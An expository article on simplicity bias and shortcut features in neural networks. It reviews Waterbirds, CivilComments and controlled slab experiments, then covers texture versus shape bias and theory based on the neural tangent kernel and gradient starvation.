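# Simplicity bias and shortcut features in neural networks and fine-tuned language models

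## Features, shortcuts and what happens when the data change

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a training procedure to find solutions that use simpler features or functions even when more complex ones fit the data as well or better. This causes harm when the simple feature is a shortcut, a property that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. For example, a neural network that classifies birds by the background of the photograph can score very well on photographs like those in its training set but misclassify a duck standing in a forest. Researchers have found the same pattern in medical imaging and in language models that screen online comments.

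### Training a network

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image or a comment, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. In a neural network the function depends on a large number of adjustable values, the weights. The loss measures how wrong the network is: for each labelled example it is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and close to zero when that probability is close to one. Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. At each step it works out how the loss would respond to a small change in every weight, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. With weights *w*, loss *L* and a small step size *η*, the update is

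*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* ∇*L*(*w*(old)).

This update does not depend on why an answer is right. Two networks that assign the same probabilities to the training labels have the same loss, even if they use different properties of the input. A network that has learned a shortcut can therefore reach minimum loss on its training set and still fail outside it, as Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) note in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*.

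A network computes several layers of intermediate values between its input and output. The values in one layer for a given input are that layer's internal representation of the input. To find out what a representation contains, researchers hold the network fixed and train a linear classifier (a weighted sum with a threshold), called a linear probe, on those values. If a probe can tell whether an image's background is water or woodland, the representation contains information about the background, but the network's answers may not depend on that information.

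Most networks in current use start from pretrained weights. Pretraining is a long first round of training on broad data; a language model, for instance, learns to predict missing or following words in a large collection of text. Fine-tuning then trains the network further on a narrower task, using labelled examples, preferences or rewards. In *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) trace shortcuts to skewed datasets, the pretrained model and the fine-tuning process.

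### Waterbirds

The standard illustration is an artificial dataset. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto scenes from another, using oceans and lakes for water and bamboo and broadleaf forest for land. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird (such as a gull, puffin or mallard) or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have water backgrounds and 95% of landbirds have land backgrounds.

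The bird's appearance is the target feature, the property that determines the correct answer. Some papers call it the core feature. The background is the shortcut feature, which many papers call "spurious" instead. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) treats the two words as near synonyms that differ in emphasis, since "spurious" tends to suggest an accident in a badly built dataset and "shortcut" a feature that models pick up easily.

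Suppose a classifier uses only the background, answering "waterbird" whenever it detects water. The counts below are invented, with equal numbers of each kind of bird to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Group | Images, 95% matched | Correct | Images, balanced | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | 475 | 250 | 250 |
| Waterbird on land | 25 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| Landbird on land | 475 | 475 | 250 | 250 |
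| Landbird on water | 25 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 1,000 | 500 (50%) |

The classifier and its accuracy within each group, 100% or 0%, are the same in both halves of the table. Only the mixture of groups changes. Two measures show the difference between groups that average accuracy hides. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group, here 0%. The group gap is accuracy on examples where the shortcut gives the right answer minus accuracy on examples where it gives the wrong one, here 100 percentage points.

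Now take a rival classifier that goes by the bird alone and gets 92% right on any background. Its group gap is zero and its worst-group accuracy is 92%. On the matched data it still loses, 92 to 95. Anyone who chose between the two by testing on fresh images from the training source would choose the background classifier. In general, if the shortcut gives the right answer on a share *p* of examples, then

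average accuracy = *p* × (accuracy where it is right) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy where it is wrong).

With *p* at 0.95, a complete collapse on the second kind of example costs five points of average accuracy.

Real networks fall between these extremes. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 4,795 Waterbirds images, only 56 of which showed a waterbird on land. It reached 100% training accuracy in every group, including those 56. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, so it had fitted the exceptions in its training set without learning a rule that covered new ones. When training stopped after one pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, not far from the invented background classifier's. The rarity of waterbirds probably also contributed to that low figure. The 56 images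 made up 5% of the waterbirds, which implies a total of about 1,100, less than a quarter of the training set.

The two halves of the table also show the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. In-distribution test data come from the same source as the training data, so their inputs and labels follow the same joint probability distribution. Out-of-distribution data follow a different one, either because the inputs are of a new kind or because features and labels are related in a new way. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) distinguish two common cases in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts. In domain generalisation, the test data come from places absent in training, such as a new hospital. In subpopulation shift, the groups stay the same but their proportions change.

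Waterbirds is an example of subpopulation shift. The training data follow a mixture *q*₁*P*₁ + … + *q*₄*P*₄, where *P*₁ to *P*₄ are the distributions of images within the four groups, and the test data follow a mixture of the same four distributions with different weights. Worst-group accuracy is useful because average accuracy cannot fall below it, whatever the new weights are. The test set shows each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds, but Sagawa and colleagues weighted the group accuracies by the training proportions, so the 97.3% average above is an in-distribution figure.

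### CivilComments

The usual counterpart in text comes from online discussion. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released nearly two million comments that people had rated for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect that would make someone want to leave the conversation. About 450,000 of them are also labeled with the identity groups they mention. Classifiers trained on such comments tend to score a comment as more toxic just because it contains a word like "gay" or "Muslim". Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2020) explain in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* that this happens because people in the training data often mention these groups to insult them. The target feature is whether the comment is abusive, and the identity word is the shortcut.

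Koh and colleagues turned the annotated comments into a benchmark with eight identities and two labels, which gives sixteen overlapping groups. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and measured 92.2% average accuracy but 56.0% in the worst group. The shortcut explains only part of this gap, although the gap resembles the one in Waterbirds. Accuracy was only 57.4% on toxic comments that mention smaller religions, where a classifier that took identity words as a sign of toxicity should do well. Toxic comments of every kind are a minority, and the model missed many of them. When Koh and colleagues instead sampled toxic and non-toxic comments equally, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2%.

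The shortcut is easier to see in a model trained to keep the losses on toxic and non-toxic comments balanced. The shares of toxic comments below are calculated from the test-set counts.

| Identity mentioned | Share of comments that are toxic | Accuracy on non-toxic comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 31.5% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| White | 28.2% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| LGBTQ | 27.5% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
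| Muslim | 23.3% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Male | 15.4% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 14.9% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Female | 13.8% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 9.4% | 92.6% | 69.2% |

The more often comments about a group are toxic, the more often the classifier flags harmless ones, with one small reversal between "male" and "other religions". A learned association between identity and toxicity would produce this pattern, but in principle so would a difference in how hard the comments are to classify. Koh and colleagues point out that annotators may disagree more about comments that mention some groups, and that the groups are too small to test this by training a separate model on each. CivilComments is therefore harder to interpret than Waterbirds, though more realistic. Its shortcut is also much weaker. Even among comments that mention Black people, more than two thirds are not toxic,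 so the identity word can influence a decision but could not serve as the whole rule, the way the background can in Waterbirds.

### Correlation, preference and failure

People often use "shortcut" without distinguishing between a fact about a dataset, a tendency of a learning procedure and a bad test result. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) separates these with a toy problem in which a network must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit the training data: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller.

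The link between position and label is a correlation in the data that exists before any training. Which rule the network learns depends on which rules the learner favors. A plain fully connected network learned position. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its design, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, rules it out. The data are identical in the two cases, so the correlation cannot fully explain the difference. The fully connected network failed only when they tested it on pictures where position no longer went with the label, and its accuracy dropped to chance.

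A shortcut needs both a correlation between a feature and the label and a learner that prefers that feature. A learner that strongly favoured backgrounds would gain nothing from them if they were balanced in the Waterbirds training data, and the 95% correlation would be harmless if the learner used only the bird. Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it alone gives the correct label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can use it, regardless of how well it predicts. In Waterbirds the background has a predictivity of 95% and the bird's species has a predictivity of 100%. A learner guided by predictivity alone would use the bird, so a network that relies on the background must be responding to something else as well.

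A shortcut causes failures only if the data change, which may never happen. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans partly by recognising the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combining this with how common pneumonia was there. Its accuracy was good on scans from the same hospitals but surprisingly low on scans from new ones.

A drop in accuracy on new data does not prove that a shortcut caused it, since the new data may be harder. In one of the WILDS datasets, the task is to find wheat heads in field photographs. Accuracy was 77.1% on held-out images from the European training sites and 51.2% on images from Australia and North America, a difference of 26 points. Koh and colleagues then trained a second model on a mixture of images that included the new regions and compared both models on the same test images. The difference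 between the two models was 14 points, which suggests that roughly half of the original drop came from harder photographs.

### Where the two ideas came from

The idea of simplicity bias began as an explanation of why large neural networks do well on new data. These networks have more weights than training examples and can fit even random labels. Classical learning theory guarantees good performance on new data only when the set of functions a learner can choose from is limited, and for networks of this size its guarantees are too loose to be useful. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) provided an early clue by reporting that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) proposed a more general account in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They drew random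 weights many millions of times for a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output, and counted how often each function appeared. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, but the ones that appeared often were all simple, by a measure based on how far their outputs can be compressed. They argued that real tasks mostly have structure, so a network with this bias will tend to arrive at a function that generalises.

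*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) identifies a gap in that argument. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of functions, whereas the newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of the one function that training returns, and no theorem connects that property to accuracy on new data. The word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption about the world look like a familiar principle of method. Shortcuts raise a further difficulty, because both kinds of account assume that new data come from the training distribution. The background classifier generalises perfectly by that standard, since it is 95% accurate on both the training images and new images from the same source.

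The term "shortcut learning", by contrast, began as a name for failures. Geirhos and colleagues collected cases that had seemed unrelated, including image classifiers that recognised cows only on grass and a language model whose accuracy fell to chance when superficial cues were removed. They also described rats that appeared to navigate a maze by colour but were smelling the paint. They defined shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Older terms for some of these problems include dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its handler.

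Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that simplicity bias, which earlier work had credited with the success of large networks, could also account for much of their brittleness. They illustrate this with a classifier that must tell white swans from bears. Colour is easy to compute and gives the right answer on nearly every picture except those of polar bears. Shape requires a more complicated function, but it would give the right answer on almost all the pictures, including those of polar bears.

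## Experiments in which a simple and a complex feature compete

To test claims about simplicity, researchers have built datasets in which they control how well each feature predicts the label and how complicated a rule is needed to use it. Photographs are less suitable because nobody can say exactly how much harder a bird is to recognise than a lake. Shah and colleagues built such controlled datasets in 2020 and concluded that simplicity bias can be "extreme", meaning that a network may use only the simplest feature and ignore all other useful ones.

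### Counting linear pieces

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the decision boundary it requires, which is the line or surface where a classifier switches from one label to the other. They consider a feature simpler if its boundary needs fewer straight pieces to reach the best accuracy the feature allows.

Their artificial examples are lists of 50 numbers, and each number is one feature. In a linear feature, positive examples have values between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples have values between −1 and −0.1, so one cut at zero separates them. In a slab feature, the labels alternate in bands. With three bands, the negative examples lie in the middle and the positive ones on either side, so separating them takes two cuts. Five bands take four cuts and seven take six. Each feature determines the label perfectly, so they are equally predictive and differ only in the rule they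 require.

One dataset combines a linear feature with 49 five-band features, and another combines a five-band feature with 49 seven-band ones. In a third, each image places a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset above a small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Every image in the first class shows a zero above a car, and every image in the second shows a one above a truck. The digits are the easier half, although this ranking is based on analogy with the slab data, not on a count of linear pieces.

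### The randomisation test

Shah and colleagues test which feature a trained network uses by breaking the link between one feature and the label while leaving everything else unchanged. They apply this test to the digit pictures.

1. Train the network in the normal way, then fix its weights.
2. Shuffle the digits across the test pictures. Each picture keeps its photograph and its label but gets a digit from another picture chosen at random. Zeros and ones are as common as before, but they no longer carry any information about the label.
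3. Measure accuracy again. If it falls to 50%, which is chance when two labels are equally common, the intact photographs did not help the network.
4. Put the digits back and shuffle the photographs instead. If accuracy does not change, the network was not using the photographs at all.

Both halves of the test are necessary because shuffling the digits would cause failure both in a network that needed only the digit and in one that needed the digit and the photograph together. The network that needed both would also fail in the last step.

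The table gives results for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on the number lists, and for four standard image classifiers on the pictures. The scores measure how well a network ranks positive examples above negative ones. A perfect ranking scores 1.00, and chance is about 0.50.

| Simple feature | Complex features | Networks | Score with the simple feature shuffled | Score with the complex features shuffled |
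|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear | 49 five-band | 6 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 1.00 |
| One five-band | 49 seven-band | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit | Photograph | 4 | 0.50 to 0.52 | 1.00 |

Shuffling 49 perfectly predictive features at once made no difference to any network, not even to its confidence. The distribution of the raw scores behind the networks' answers stayed practically the same, so the networks answered as confidently for a zero above a truck, a combination absent from training, as for a zero above a car. Shah and colleagues point out that a safeguard that flags inputs as unusual when the network's confidence is low could miss such cases.

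The networks were able to learn the harder features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature and trained on the same number of examples, the networks reached 100% accuracy with the slab features. GoogLeNet, one of the image classifiers, reached 95.4% on the cars and trucks alone. When the data had 249 complex features and one simple one, a network with 2,000 hidden units still used only the simple one. Other optimisers, activation functions and regularisation settings gave the same result, and Shah and colleagues proved a version of it for a network with one hidden layer.

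The starting weights affected which features the network used. Shah and colleagues took a network that already classified by seven-band features, blended its weights with random ones, and trained it on data that also contained a linear feature. When at most half of the blend came from the trained network, the blended network ended up using only the linear feature. With a larger share, it still relied on the bands, though much less than before. Even the unblended network came to use the linear feature as well. The other results may therefore not apply to pretrained networks, which do not start from random weights.

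### A simple feature that predicts less well

In the datasets above the simple feature is perfect, so a network that uses nothing else loses no accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues also tried a worse one. In the noisy version of the linear feature, 10% of examples have a value between −0.1 and 0.1 that carries no information about the label. A classifier that goes by this feature has to guess on those examples and gets half of them right, so its best possible accuracy is

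1 − 0.10/2 = 95%.

The other 49 features, with seven bands each, still determined the label perfectly. But six fully connected networks of different sizes reached test accuracies of only 94.0% to 94.9%, and shuffling the noisy feature lowered them all to just under 50%. These were the best networks from a search over 180 combinations of training settings.

The same networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training data, so they had fitted most of the ambiguous examples, presumably by memorising them. Any one of the seven-band features would have classified both those examples and new ones correctly. The Waterbirds network also fitted all 56 of its training images of waterbirds on land and then did badly on new ones. In the slab data, accuracy suffers even on new examples from the same source as the training data, so simplicity bias can reduce accuracy even when the data don't change.

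Shah and colleagues tested two standard ways of making networks more reliable. The first was an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several separately trained networks. When all the features had five bands, different networks came to rely on different features, and combining ten of them improved on an individual accuracy of about 75% by roughly 20%. But when one feature was linear and noisy, every network used it and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten all stayed at 75%. Half of that feature's values were uninformative, so 75% is the highest accuracy a classifier can reach using it alone.

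The second was adversarial training, in which an algorithm alters each training input, within a set limit, to damage the network's answer as much as possible. A classifier that relies on many features is harder to fool, so this training should reward the use of complex features. Shah and colleagues tried it on data with ten five-band and ten seven-band features. A classifier that used all twenty could withstand alterations of up to about 0.62 in size, and one that used only the five-band features could withstand about 0.30. Networks with 1,000 units per layer learned to withstand alterations of up to 0.25 using only the five-band features. Beyond 0.30, where they would have needed the seven-band features, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%. On the digit pictures, adversarial training raised accuracy on altered images from almost zero to between 98% and 99%, but the networks still did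 not use the photographs.

### Varying predictivity and availability separately

Networks also favour one feature over another when both need only one linear piece, so the number of pieces cannot fully explain the preference. Hermann and colleagues built data of this kind to separate a feature's predictivity from its availability.

Each of their examples starts from two hidden numbers, *s* for the shortcut feature and *c* for the target feature. The sign of each number indicates the label, though not always correctly. They fixed the target feature's predictivity at 0.9 by drawing *c* from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred at 1.28 for positive examples and −1.28 for negative ones. For a shortcut with predictivity 0.85, the centres are 1.04 and −1.04.

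The network never sees *s* and *c* directly. It sees 100 numbers that mix the two, and the way they are mixed sets their availability. Hermann and colleagues had two controls:

- **Amplification** multiplies a feature by a constant *α* before adding it to the input. The shortcut contributes *α* × *s* × *w*, where *w* is a random direction of length 1. A larger *α* gives the feature a wider range of values, and repeating a feature across the input has the same effect.
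- **Nesting** passes a feature through a random network with a chosen number of layers. To recover the feature, the trained network has to undo those layers.

Neither control changes how well a feature predicts the label.

Some use of the shortcut is justified in this setting, since the two features together predict better than either does alone. With predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85, and the correlation of 0.6 within each class that Hermann and colleagues used, the best linear rule gives the target feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. Shortcut bias is therefore the reliance beyond what this optimal classifier would show:

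shortcut bias = reliance(network) − reliance(optimal classifier).

To measure reliance, they record the classifier's answers *ŷ*, coded as 0 or 1, at *n* = 900 points spread evenly over the possible values of *s* and *c*, and compute

reliance = (2/*n*) × ( |Σ *ŷ* sign(*s*)| − |Σ *ŷ* sign(*c*)| ).

A classifier scores 1 if it uses only the shortcut, −1 if it uses only the target feature, and 0 if it uses both equally.

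When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the one with greater amplification. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they favoured it even if it was less predictive. The paper plots the decision boundary of one network with a shortcut bias of 0.53. The bias towards the shortcut also grew when Hermann and colleagues kept the amplification equal and nested only the target feature under extra layers.

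Bias toward the shortcut also depends on the network's design. It increased with the number of layers when the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the target feature, at a predictivity of 0.85. Hermann and colleagues then compared activation functions, the operations a network applies between its layers, at equal predictivities of 0.9 and a 32-fold difference in amplification. Networks with the common nonlinear functions ReLU or tanh had more bias than linear networks, which can compute only weighted sums of their inputs. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce the bias, and the researchers' mathematical analysis leads to the same conclusion.

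They repeated the experiment with pictures, using a circle for the shortcut and a square for the target feature. The value of each feature set the colour of its shape. They amplified the shortcut by increasing the circle's area, or pixel footprint, from 400 pixels, less than 1% of the image, to as much as five times that size. The network was ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50 used on Waterbirds. When the two shapes were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle increased with the circle's size. At four times the area, the network relied more on the circle even when the square was more predictive. Size could therefore help to explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually take up more of a photograph than the object does.

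Hermann and colleagues tested this idea on Waterbirds. They sampled images so that the bird gave the right label 99% of the time, varied how often the background did, and trained ResNet-18 from scratch. As the background became more predictive, the accuracy gap between images with matching and mismatched backgrounds grew much faster than it would for a statistically optimal classifier. They found the same with celebrity photographs, where the label was whether annotators had marked the face as attractive and the second feature was whether the person was smiling.

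They then made the background less available without changing how well it predicted the label. Enlarging the bird, blanking out parts of the background, removing its colour, blurring it or adding noise all made the network rely more on the bird. They also tested a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, keeping its weights fixed and training only a new output layer. Similar manipulations affected this network too, though pretraining reduced its dependence on the background.

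The comparison with an optimal classifier probably makes the networks look worse than they are. An optimal classifier is given the correct bird and background for each image, whereas ResNet-18 had to learn to recognise both from about 1,200 images. The background manipulations do not depend on that comparison, so they are the stronger evidence.

### What a network can detect before training

Experimenters can't set a feature's availability in advance in ordinary photographs, but Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that an untrained network gives a good indication of it. They drew ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, passed the pictures through image networks with random weights, and trained linear probes on the upper layers. The probes recovered colour best, then shape, then texture, all well above chance.

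They then trained networks on pictures in which two of the features predicted the label equally well. The ranking stayed the same, with the networks favouring colour over shape and shape over texture. Sometimes the less favoured feature was harder to decode after training than before, although it predicted the label perfectly.

A second experiment used lists of 32 ones and zeros. The first half of each list contained an easy feature that a weighted sum can extract. The second half contained a hard feature that depends on whether certain digits match, which no weighted sum can detect. The hard feature gave the right label 90% of the time. Hermann and Lampinen varied the easy feature's accuracy from 50% (chance) to 100%, and measured reliance on each feature by making the other uninformative in the test data. A five-layer network used the hard feature when the easy one was close to chance.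 As the easy feature became more accurate, the network shifted toward it, and at 80% it already relied on the easy feature more than the hard one.

The network relied more on the less predictive feature here, as in the noisy slab data, but the change was gradual and the network could rely partly on each feature. This gradual change is harder to see in Shah and colleagues' experiments, where the networks used one feature or the other almost exclusively.

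### Texture and shape in natural images

The best-known preference in networks trained on photographs is for texture over shape. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested it in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* by filling the silhouettes of 40 objects with the surface of a different object. VGG-19, a network trained on ImageNet, ranked the shape's label first for only five of them, and on average ranked it 209th among its possible answers. Shape mattered more for rigid, man-made objects than for animals, where texture dominated.

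A second group of researchers used an algorithm to put the texture of one object onto the shape of another, such as an elephant's skin on a cat. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reports that people identified the objects almost entirely by shape, even though they saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds. Networks trained on ImageNet had a texture bias of between 57.1% and 82.8%, depending on their design.

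These percentages depend partly on how researchers build the test images. Hermann and colleagues cite an experiment by Alexa Tartaglini and two co-authors in which the texture covered the background as well as the object. When they made the background texture fainter, networks classified by shape more often. This fits the finding about pixel footprint, since a texture that fills the frame covers far more pixels than an outline. It may also explain why shape beat texture in Hermann and Lampinen's pictures, where the texture appeared only within the object. Image networks therefore probably don't have a fixed preference for texture.

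It is also unclear what counts as shape. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks trained only on natural photographs became sensitive to small differences in shape and could account for many human judgements about it. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same line of work as Baker and colleagues' study, reports that Kubilius and colleagues measured about 40% accuracy on silhouettes. That is far from perfect, but a network with no information about shape could not achieve it.

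Baker and colleagues tried to resolve the disagreement by separating local contours, such as the curve of an ear, from the overall arrangement of an object's parts. When they disrupted the arrangement and kept the local contours, human accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. When they altered the local contours and kept the arrangement, people still recognized the objects easily, but the networks failed. On this account, networks do use shape, but only the shape of local contours.

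*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) scores models on their sensitivity to the overall arrangement of parts and finds that they differ. Models with higher scores relied more on the foreground and performed better on noisy images. The paper argues against treating shape and texture as alternatives, since a robust system would use both.

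In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues reported in *iScience* that the weakness persists, after comparing people with more than 200 networks of many designs. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. They turned some into black silhouettes and reduced others to a texture, such as fur. In a third group, they filled the frame with many small objects, which preserved the details but destroyed the usual outline. No network matched the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when recognition depended on the silhouette alone.

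The comparison includes so many designs that a few outdated models are unlikely to explain the result. But the result does not establish what the networks rely on in ordinary photographs. A black silhouette is an unusual input for a network trained on photographs, and a network might fail on it because it ignores overall shape or because it has learned to recognise shape only together with texture. Texture is also not always a shortcut in the sense used here. Fur is a real property of cats, and it is a poor guide only when something else has fur or when the surface is hard to see.

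### How extreme the bias is

Simplicity bias is extreme on the slab data and the digit pictures, but Shah and colleagues present the extension to real data as a conjecture, and there are reasons to expect a weaker effect there. Slab features belong to a family of periodic functions that gradient descent cannot learn when the number of bands is large. Shah and colleagues answer that networks learn five and seven bands quickly, which is true when no simpler feature is present. But few natural features have a label that flips back and forth as a single quantity increases, so the slabs may exaggerate the usual gap between simple and complex features. The digit pictures contain real photographs of cars and trucks, but each is paired with a very easy digit that always predicts the label, so the network makes almost no errors from which to learn about the vehicles.

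Networks trained on more natural data tend to use several features at once. For example, the fully trained Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues still classified 60.0% of its worst group correctly, so it relied only partly on the background. Pretraining probably reduced its reliance on the background.

A network can also represent a feature without using it, and the randomisation test detects only use. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments on lists of ones and zeros, probes could reliably decode the hard feature only when the network was using it. But Hermann and Lampinen cite earlier work on image networks by Hermann and Simon Kornblith, which found that shape was easier to decode than texture from the convolutional layers of a network trained on ImageNet, even though such networks tend to classify by texture. Retraining only the last layer of a network that relies on a shortcut can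 also recover much of the lost accuracy, so the earlier layers must contain some information about the target feature.

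## Why gradient descent favours the easy feature

Networks often rely on an easy feature even when they can learn a harder and more reliable one. Theorists have proposed several causes for different parts of this behaviour. Differences in learning speed explain why a network picks up the easy feature first. Other accounts explain why it then stops learning, why long training does not correct this reliance, and why the network leans towards simple functions before training starts. Most of the mathematics concerns networks far simpler than the ones people use.

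### Learning speed

When gradient descent changes the weights to correct the output on one photograph, the outputs on other photographs change as well. The neural tangent kernel measures these side effects. For two inputs *x* and *x*′ it is

*K*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*′),

where *f* is the network's output and ∇*f* lists how strongly that output responds to each weight. The kernel is large when the same weights matter in the same way for both inputs, so that correcting one also moves the other. In an extremely wide network, under a common choice of starting weights, no weight moves far during training and the kernel stays almost constant. Mathematicians can then solve for the whole course of training.

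The errors on *n* training examples form a list of *n* numbers. Certain patterns in this list, the eigenvectors of the kernel, shrink independently of one another. Each such direction *i* has an eigenvalue *λᵢ*, which is large when examples that share the pattern reinforce one another's updates. For squared-error loss and step size *η*, Lim and colleagues give the error after training time *t* as

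error along *i* at time *t* = exp(−*ηλᵢt*) × error along *i* at the start.

Suppose that the background of a photograph corresponds to a direction with *λ* = 10 and the bird to one with *λ* = 0.1. When *ηt* reaches 0.5, the background direction has exp(−5), or about 0.7%, of its error left. The bird direction has exp(−0.05), or about 95%, and needs a hundred times as much training to reach 0.7%. If training stops early, the network has learned the background but very little about the bird, which fits the 6.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after one pass through the data.

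In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019), Cao, Fang and colleagues proved that the training of very wide networks splits up in this way. They also showed that when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, functions that vary slowly across the surface are easier to learn than functions that vary quickly. This preference, called spectral bias, also appears in ordinary networks. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), networks trained to reproduce a sum of sine waves fitted the slow waves first, even when the fast ones had larger amplitudes. Small changes to the weights also damaged the fast waves more than the slow ones.

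*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) describes a benefit of the same tendency. When some training labels are wrong, accuracy on clean test data rises sharply at first, which suggests that the network fits the correct labels before the errors. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found spectral bias in modern image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But changes that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to raise the learned function's frequency overall and lower it only near the examples of each class, so a lower frequency is not always better.

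The number of bands in the slab experiments of Shah and colleagues works like a frequency, so spectral bias would lead a network to learn a linear feature before a seven-band one. It is less obvious why a lake should be a low-frequency feature and a duck a high-frequency one. Lim and colleagues suggest instead that shortcuts have large eigenvalues because many examples share them. They proved that in a linear network trained on clustered data, directions that point towards larger clusters have larger eigenvalues.

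Lim and colleagues also looked for this pattern in nonlinear networks. In a small convolutional network trained on Waterbirds, the directions with large eigenvalues responded mainly to the background. In a pretrained ResNet-18, they compared the true labels with "shortcut labels", which describe what the network had learned to detect. The shortcut labels aligned more closely with the top eigenvectors than the true labels did, both on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. However, they had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's test predictions, which makes this alignment less surprising.

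Speed can explain the order in which a network learns features, but not the final result. According to the formula above, the error in every direction with a positive eigenvalue eventually disappears. A slow feature would therefore catch up if training continued at the same rate, but with the usual loss function, training slows down.

### Starved gradients

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss instead of squared error. For two labels the loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−*m*)), where *m* is the margin: the size of the network's output, with a positive sign if the answer is right and a negative one if it is wrong. Each example's contribution to the gradient carries the factor

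1/(1 + e^*m*).

The factor is 0.5 when the network gives both classes equal probability (*m* = 0), 0.12 at a margin of 2 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. An example that the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore has almost no further effect on the weights, whichever feature produced the confidence.

Shah and colleagues built pictures that each show a digit above a vehicle. At the start of training, learning about either half reduces the loss, but the network learns about the digit faster. Once the digit alone gives every picture a margin of 5, the signal for learning about the vehicle is about a seventy-fifth of its initial strength, and it continues to shrink as the margin grows.

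*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for when a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) defined it precisely in *Gradient Starvation*. One feature starves another if increasing the strength of the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. For very wide networks with two labels and cross-entropy loss, they proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker when the same examples carry both.

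The simplest demonstration by Pezeshki and colleagues uses points on a plane. When a straight line could not quite separate the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a vertical line could separate the classes with a narrow gap. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the data. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not make the network use the second coordinate.

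If starvation is the cause, limiting the network's confidence should help, because it keeps the gradient from vanishing. Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on the squared size of the outputs and tested it on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell low digits from high ones. The digit's colour agrees with the label in 80% to 90% of training images but in only 10% of test images. An ordinary network got 23.7% of the test images right, while a penalised one got 68.4% right. A network that saw only grey images reached 73.0%.

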